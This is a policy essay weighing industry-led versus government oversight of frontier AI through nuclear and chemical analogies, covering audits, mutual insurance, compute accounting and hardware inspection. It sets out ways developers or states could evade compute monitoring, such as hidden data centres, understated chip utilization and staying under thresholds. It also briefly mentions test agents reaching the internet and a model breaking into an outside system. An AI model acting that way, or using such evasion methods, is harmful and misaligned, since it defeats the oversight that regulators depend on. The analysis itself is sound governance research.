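| Company safety policies | The company | The company | The company, sometimes with outside evaluators | Nobody outside, unless a broken promise misleads customers |
| White House Accord | The companies, with the White House | The company | An auditor that the company hires | Nobody |
| Planned standards body | Its member companies | Probably the company | Probably auditors that the body certifies | Not yet decided |
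| EU code of practice | Independent experts, with comments from companies and others | The company | The European Commission, with independent evaluators in many cases | The European Commission, under the AI Act |
| California's 2025 law | The state for the duties, the company for its policy | The company | State officials, from the company's reports | Courts, at the attorney general's request |
| Paris declaration | Governments and companies | The company | Independent evaluators "where appropriate" | Nobody |

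### Expertise and speed, or self-interest?

Supporters of a leading role for companies say that only companies understand the technology well enough and that detailed laws would soon be out of date. Mondaq's analysis uses this argument to support independent audits, in which the government requires effective controls but leaves the technical details to companies and evaluators. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord balances regulation with room for innovation, including innovation in safety.

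The argument about speed has some support. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not fine the makers of general-purpose models until August 2026. The accord's first auditors are due three months after the signing. But six companies can act quickly on a one-page text that leaves the hard questions open. The comparison will be fairer once they have to decide what counts as failing an audit.

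The expertise argument for industry-first governance is weaker for AI than it was for chemical plants, because some governments have hired their own experts. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tests leading models itself. But governments mostly lack a right to see what happens inside a company before it releases a model.

Khan, who chaired the FTC from 2021 to 2025, thinks self-regulation mainly serves to keep governments from regulating. She points to Meta, which began setting up its own oversight schemes around 2018. Juries later heard that, at the time, the company was concealing evidence that its products harmed young people. She says laws on defective products, negligence and consumer protection already apply to AI, and that officials should enforce them while Congress considers compulsory testing and independent supervision.

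Her account of Anthropic's position is incomplete. She writes that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed letting the companies police themselves. Anthropic has also called for a new agency that could test frontier models and block a dangerous release, according to *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026), which compares five companies' proposals.

The five companies disagree a good deal. OpenAI wants a larger role for an existing federal testing centre but does not say whether the centre should be able to stop a release. Google wants companies to certify their own models to a supervised body. In 2023 Microsoft proposed licences for powerful models. Meta rejects review before release and instead offers to give the government partly trained models and technical staff to examine them.

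The companies' proposals also differ on auditors. Anthropic suggests assigning assessors at random, so that companies could not pick lenient ones. Google proposes that established audit firms at first check mainly whether a company followed its own process. The chemical industry's auditors did much the same after 2005, with no measurable effect on pollution or accidents. Meta's proposal does not mention outside audits.

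Michael Hiltzik, a columnist for the Los Angeles Times, argues that AI companies welcome regulation only if they have designed it. He doubts that the testing centre OpenAI favours could be independent, because almost every AI company belongs to a consortium run by the centre's parent agency. He compares this with a 2022 request by the cryptocurrency executive Sam Bankman-Fried, who asked Congress to put his industry under a regulator that was underfunded and overworked. Membership of a consortium is weak evidence of regulatory capture, though, because an agency that writes technical standards has to consult people who build the technology.

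Smaller developers worry about being excluded, as well as about rules being too lenient. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Cohere signed the Paris declaration two months later, so it seems to accept having rules but object to who writes them. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has likewise warned against letting companies use safety to lobby for rules that would protect them from competitors.

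Lawmakers can reduce that danger by exempting small companies from the costly parts. California's 2025 law applies most of its duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A private standards body is harder to design fairly. If large customers demand its certificate, Cohere may need approval from an organisation that three of its biggest competitors set up.

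## Could AI copy declarations, safeguards or peer review?

The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning is modeled on a financial regulator, but other proposals for AI borrow from the chemical and nuclear industries. AI companies could inspect one another, as nuclear operators do. An international agency could keep accounts of computing power, as the IAEA does for plutonium. Or governments could declare AI facilities to one another and let inspectors check the declarations, as they do under the chemical treaty. Companies could start peer review on their own, but international accounts and declarations would need agreements between states.

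### An INPO for AI

David Victor, a policy scholar on INPO's advisory board, argued for peer review in the Los Angeles Times in September 2026. He thinks regulation has two jobs, learning about new risks and punishing firms that break rules, and he attributes INPO's success to doing only the first. A manager will probably say more about a mistake to a visitor who can't fine the company. Victor would start with a few big companies working in the United States, since they control most of the frontier market, and expand from there. He warns that waiting will make this harder, because more companies, in China and elsewhere, will reach the frontier.

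The companies would pay for the scheme, write its standards and supply or hire the reviewers. The government would intervene only if a company ignored serious advice. In Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Akhil Bhardwaj, who studies organisational disasters at the University of Bath, proposes a similar arrangement in which companies would test one another's models before release and agree on limits for certain abilities. He thinks private coordination works only within a wider system of public authority.

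Most American power companies were not competing for customers, so they could lend INPO their best people. Victor accepts that AI companies won't want to part with key engineers or reveal their secrets. He would hire engineers who worry about AI safety and pay them well enough to stay. That could work for a time, but a reviewer who has left the laboratories may soon fall behind the engineers still there, and one who wants to return has a reason not to offend a future employer.

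A narrower review would ease the secrecy problem. A reviewer can check whether test agents can reach the internet, and how soon staff would notice, without learning how the company trains its models. Both questions mattered in July's attack on Hugging Face.

Rivalry is harder to overcome. If reviewers from Google persuaded OpenAI to delay a model by three months, Google might win some of OpenAI's customers, so OpenAI would have reason to distrust the advice. The reviewers might also go easy on one another so that every company could release its models on time. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes AI leaders who increasingly think a slowdown may be necessary but can't risk slowing down alone. According to Fortune (2026), the companies want neutral, government-backed checks that hold all of them to the same rules at the same time. Peer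 review could reassure each company that the others had slowed down, but it couldn't force any of them to do so.

### Could an insurer supply the pressure?

Nuclear operators also jointly own an insurer, and AI companies have no equivalent. Trout examines whether insurance could make AI developers more careful than the threat of lawsuits alone would. He first explains why they may take too little care. A company cannot pay out more than it owns, so a disaster that costs ten times its assets is no worse for its shareholders than one that just bankrupts it. Safety research costs money immediately and benefits rivals too, while competing for customers pushes companies to spend on new products instead. Young companies with confident founders may also underestimate rare disasters.

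An insurer could correct some of this by charging riskier companies more, inspecting them or refusing to cover them. It could also pay for safety research that no single company would fund. But insurance can make a company more careless, so the insurer improves safety only if its inspections and conditions outweigh that effect.

Trout favours a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual that the developers own, because insurers that compete for customers may underprice the risk. It would cover a few major companies for the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. He doubts that such an insurer will form by default. The government would need to make the insurance compulsory and rule out "pure captives", insurers that a company sets up to cover only itself. A company insured this way would mostly be moving money between its own accounts.

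Trout's argument rests on economic theory and other industries' experience, since nobody has a record of insuring AI catastrophes. The lack of a record also makes the premium hard to set. A mutual with five or six members could not spread a very large loss far, so it might need a government guarantee above some limit. It could still be worth having for its inspections, because each member would pay for the others' carelessness and so have a reason to check for it. But only a legislature can make the insurance compulsory, so this plan also depends on the government.

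Victor thinks the government may be AI's biggest problem, because it seems to have lost the ability to intervene credibly, whoever is president. He also doubts that the incidents so far have been bad enough to bring about serious self-regulation. This leaves a large gap in his proposal, since INPO's advice to Peach Bottom took effect only after the NRC had shut the plant. The European Commission could supply some of the missing pressure through its power to fine. Without a regulator of that kind, an INPO for AI would be more like WANO, which helps operators that want advice and can do little about the rest.

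### What an "IAEA for AI" would count

People use "IAEA for AI" to mean anything from a research forum to a world regulator. The version closest to nuclear safeguards would keep records of chips, data centres and large training runs.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how declarations and safeguards might work for AI. Companies would notify their government before a large training run, report their big data centres and give auditors anonymised records of how much their chips were used. An International AI Agency would monitor whether governments enforced these rules. Only countries that met its standards could import the most advanced chips, which would give countries a reason to join.

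Chips are the easiest of the three to count. A registry could give each one an identity number and track it from manufacture to disposal. Belfield notes that many steps in the supply chain involve only one to three companies, while the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. Large data centres are also hard to hide, because they use a lot of electricity and give off heat that satellites can detect. But Wasil and colleagues note that a government could put one underground, build it inside a power station or fill it with older, untracked chips.

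Training runs are much harder to verify. Their size is usually measured in floating-point operations, which are individual calculations with decimal numbers. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ of these operations.

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that the company gets 40 percent of that speed for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds:

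100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations

If the company's records account for 95 percent of this work, the other 5 percent is about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to train an undeclared model above the EU threshold. To rule one out, inspectors would have to account for all but 3.2 percent of the total, or all but 0.32 percent with a million chips. Inspectors face the same difficulty at large plutonium plants.

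The company could also misreport how heavily it used its chips. If it claimed 35 percent utilization instead of 40, it would hide 3.9 × 10²⁵ operations, almost four times the threshold, and an inspector could not detect this by counting the chips.

No government can yet check such figures independently. Ansari (2026) found in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU's threshold and the American reporting rule that President Trump revoked in 2025 both relied on companies' own reports.

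### Why computing is not like plutonium

Inspectors can check a plutonium account by weighing the stock, but a finished calculation leaves nothing to weigh, so they depend on records made at the time. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes making such a record with equipment placed where a data centre connects to the outside world, so that nobody has to trust a device inside each chip. The record would provide raw evidence of what the cluster did, which inspectors would still have to interpret.

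The AI threshold is also less stable than the IAEA's threshold of 8 kg of plutonium, which reflects how much material a bomb needs and changes slowly if at all. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations reflects what models of a certain size could do when legislators chose it. Ansari reports that the computing used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, and that some researchers want to raise the threshold to 10²⁶. Better algorithms also reduce the computing needed for any given ability. Raising the threshold may therefore exempt models as dangerous as those it used to cover, but leaving it unchanged will require regulators to supervise more and more ordinary models.

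Developers can also stay below a threshold without giving up much ability. They can improve an existing model with a little extra training, use a large model to teach a small one, or enlarge a model after its first training run. They can also let the finished model use more computing power for each answer, which a limit on training doesn't cover.

Finally, a model's weights can be copied without removing the original, whereas the theft of 8 kg of plutonium leaves a shortfall in the accounts. The thief also doesn't need 100,000 chips, because running a model takes far fewer than training it. Accounts of computing power could help to detect the training of a new frontier model, but they would be almost no help in tracing copies of existing ones.

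### What inspectors could do now

Ansari sorted 20 ways of monitoring and controlling AI hardware by how close they are to working. The table gives examples.

| Readiness | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud companies' billing records | They miss chips that a developer owns itself |
| Usable now | Electricity monitoring | It cannot tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling |
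| Usable now | Visits to data centres | They take a lot of staff and are not continuous |
| Near term | Locating a chip by how fast it answers a signal | Someone might build equipment to fake the location |
| Needs research | Meters inside chips that count operations | No working prototype |
| Needs research | Cryptographic proof of how a company trained a model | The methods are at an early stage |
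| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several governments enter their keys | Nobody has settled what happens if one government doesn't respond |

The location check relies on the speed of light. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within a few thousandths of a second, it cannot be in Europe. By one estimate, setting up and running a network of such servers would cost under $1 million over several years.

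Some of the ready methods have passed only easy tests. For example, software can recognise AI training from a data centre's power use and network traffic with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it on an operator who is trying to disguise the training.

The tools that a treaty would need most are the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that chip meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become common enough to matter. By then more countries may be able to make advanced chips, and the plan is practical because there are few manufacturers. Ansari suggests aiming for hardware that shows tampering, as an IAEA seal does, since no chip can resist every attack by a government that has it in its own laboratory.

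In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) think this waiting is unnecessary. They propose "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could read internal messages, code and records of computing jobs, question staff and examine hardware, but could not change anything. Companies already keep most of these records for their own use. To look for hidden projects, inspectors would compare the chips at declared sites with the manufacturers' production and sales records.

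This would probably make it hard to cheat at an inspected company, but it would also expose nearly everything the company knows to a foreign rival. Choussat and Khoja reply that states can already steal most of these secrets by hacking companies or bribing their staff. But a government may tolerate a risk of theft and still refuse to hand over the same material. Chemical firms accepted foreign inspectors partly because the rules let the firms cover what a competitor would want to see. According to Chatham House, China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes, and the United States prefers to shield its industry from regulation.

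Some recent proposals would have inspectors verify more than the size of a training run. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that companies spend at least 70 percent of their computing on serving outside customers and 25 percent on safety work that others can see. Auditors inside the companies would check these shares, so they would need to know each job's purpose as well as its size. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments halt dangerous advances until development can safely continue. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how to check limits on research itself, and warns that such studies could also guide evaders.

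Technical studies can settle only part of this question. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) covers whether tracking and inspection methods would work, but not the legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. In Iran, the IAEA had methods that worked, but its inspectors still couldn't get in.

### Declaring models and data centres

Under a chemical-style system, an AI company would send its government a yearly form. The form might list the company's large data centres, its stock of advanced chips, its finished and planned training runs, and where it stored the weights of its most capable models. The government would combine the forms and pass them to an international body, whose inspectors would visit some of the sites.

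A list of dangerous abilities, such as designing a nerve agent, could replace the treaty's schedules of chemicals. But while a chemical manufacturer knows that it is making phosgene, an AI developer often learns what a model can do only after training it, as Belfield notes, and sometimes only after releasing it. A forecast of next year's production would therefore be much less informative for AI than for chemicals. Companies could declare the size of a planned training run in advance, but they would have to report the model's abilities later and correct the report as testers found more.

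Managed access could protect the weights during a visit, because inspectors seldom need a copy of the model. To check that a server holds the model the company declared, its staff can compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and compare it with the declared one. To test whether the model helps with nerve agents, inspectors can question it on the company's machines and take away only the scores. The OPCW's blinded chemical tests work on much the same principle. To stop the company from preparing a harmless copy for the visit, inspectors could choose the server.

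Chips might eventually prove such results without an inspector on site. Some already have a sealed area that can confirm which program ran there without revealing the data. According to Ansari, however, this does not yet work across many AI chips at once, and frontier training runs use thousands.

### What the OPCW can and cannot ask

The OPCW has started to study AI, though mainly as a tool for chemists. It set up a working group of 15 specialists from science and industry for 2025 and published their report, *Artificial Intelligence*, in March 2026. The group concluded that AI already helps chemists find ways to make a compound and predict its toxicity, and that someone could misuse the same tools to design poisons with less time and expertise. Automated laboratories that customers run remotely might also remove some of the usual signs of weapons work.

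Several of the group's 16 recommendations concern companies. The group says the OPCW should keep a list of firms that sell AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, paying special attention to tools that anyone can use without an identity check, and try to make the firms aware of the risks. It also says the OPCW should draw up warning signs for national authorities, such as unusual patterns of questions or anonymous access for sensitive questions.

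The group also wants the OPCW itself to use AI. Software would turn old and new declarations into searchable data and flag inconsistencies, and a human expert would approve the records. That could help inspectors make better choices about which plants to inspect, but it would not help them find undeclared sites like Syria's.

As Sofi points out, the OPCW cannot make a private AI company in San Francisco submit its test results or consult the organisation before releasing a model. Any such duty would have to come from national law.

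Sofi proposes a law of that kind, which would require companies to give the results of their chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests to an outside body with the expertise to judge them. This is a modest form of declaration, and probably the most practical one, because a single government could begin without a treaty and the OPCW already has many of the chemists needed. The results would need careful handling, since a list of the dangerous questions a model answers well would be useful to a poisoner. The chemical treaty's confidentiality rules would be a reasonable starting point for this.

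### Is the nuclear comparison any use?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It sorts them into four areas: the early years of a powerful technology, rivalry between states, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. The IAEA often came up as a model, but most analyses also stressed its limits as a model, citing its trouble with enforcement, the speed of AI development, the role of private companies, and the lack of a shared shock like Hiroshima.

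Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. It gives researchers a vocabulary for deterrence and arms races, makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, and shows what to avoid. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union rejected it, seeing it as a way to preserve the American lead. China could object to Belfield's agreement on chips for the same reason. Hatz included only studies that used nuclear history to make recommendations for AI, so the number of works is weak evidence of how many experts favour nuclear models.

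Critics say AI is too unlike nuclear technology to be governed the same way. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) argued that the IAEA succeeded because bombs need rare materials that leave measurable traces, while AI is software with countless uses. They preferred approval in stages, as for new medicines, and an expert panel like the one on climate change. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) adds that even an old atomic bomb transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes more useful by degrees. It also notes that smugglers have moved advanced chips into China despite export controls.

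Defenders mostly accept these differences and propose monitoring hardware instead of software. Hatz cites Baker's argument that verification could become about as manageable as in nuclear arms control if it focuses on chips and researchers prepare the methods early. Much then depends on how long frontier models will need huge, conspicuous data centres. Belfield admits that his plan would lose much of its appeal if developers could spread training over many places. Ansari reports that startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on machines in several continents. Those are small by frontier standards, so for now the defenders have the better case on new frontier models. The critics are right about models that already exist, because keeping track of chips does nothing to recall them.

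Even if the counting worked, enforcement would still depend on powerful governments. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, argues that an AI agreement could still be worthwhile because it wouldn't have to last forever. If it held for ten or thirty years, researchers could use the time to learn how to control advanced systems.

### Would AI companies make good leaders?

The chemical and nuclear cases suggest that firms are best suited to lead governance when one firm's accident costs its competitors money. AI companies only partly meet this condition. Bhardwaj notes that American support for nuclear power fell from 69 percent in 1977 to 46 percent in 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident. An AI disaster could damage every AI company in the same way. After a smaller accident, however, customers may move to a competitor, and no common insurer makes the other companies pay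 part of the loss.

Outsiders can measure some of the results by testing released models for dangerous abilities and counting the incidents that companies have to report. They can see much less of what happens inside a company before release, where the break-ins of 2026 began.

A regulator also has to keep inspecting. The United States has no federal agency with that duty for frontier AI. It is too early to judge how the European Commission will use its new power to fine.

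Industry leadership tends to do harm when firms set the threshold that decides who must follow the rules. In Europe the law sets the threshold, but companies measure their own models, so it would be a bad sign if they reported a cluster of models trained with just under 10²⁵ operations. In their own safety policies, companies decide which abilities count as dangerous and can later revise that decision.

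Rules with high fixed costs are a smaller danger, at least if they apply only to very large training runs, because a company that can afford such a run can usually afford the paperwork too. Peer review could be a greater burden, because a small AI developer could not spare many senior engineers to visit its competitors. The largest companies could hire permanent reviewers instead.

A programme also fails if it never expels anyone. Because there are only a handful of frontier companies, a peer-review body could know its members well. But expelling one would do that company little harm, and the others could no longer see what it was doing.

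The current plans are weakest at getting serious findings to someone who can act on them. Under the White House Accord, auditors report to a committee of the company's own board. A peer-review scheme could keep ordinary advice private but require reviewers to tell a regulator about certain events, such as a model breaking into an outside system. Managers would be a little less candid, but the regulator would not have to wait for the victim to announce the attack.

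These conditions matter much less if a government breaks the rules. A state that ran a secret AI project, or ordered a company to run one, could keep peer reviewers out and leave the project off its declarations. Other governments would then have to find the chips themselves and decide what to do about them.
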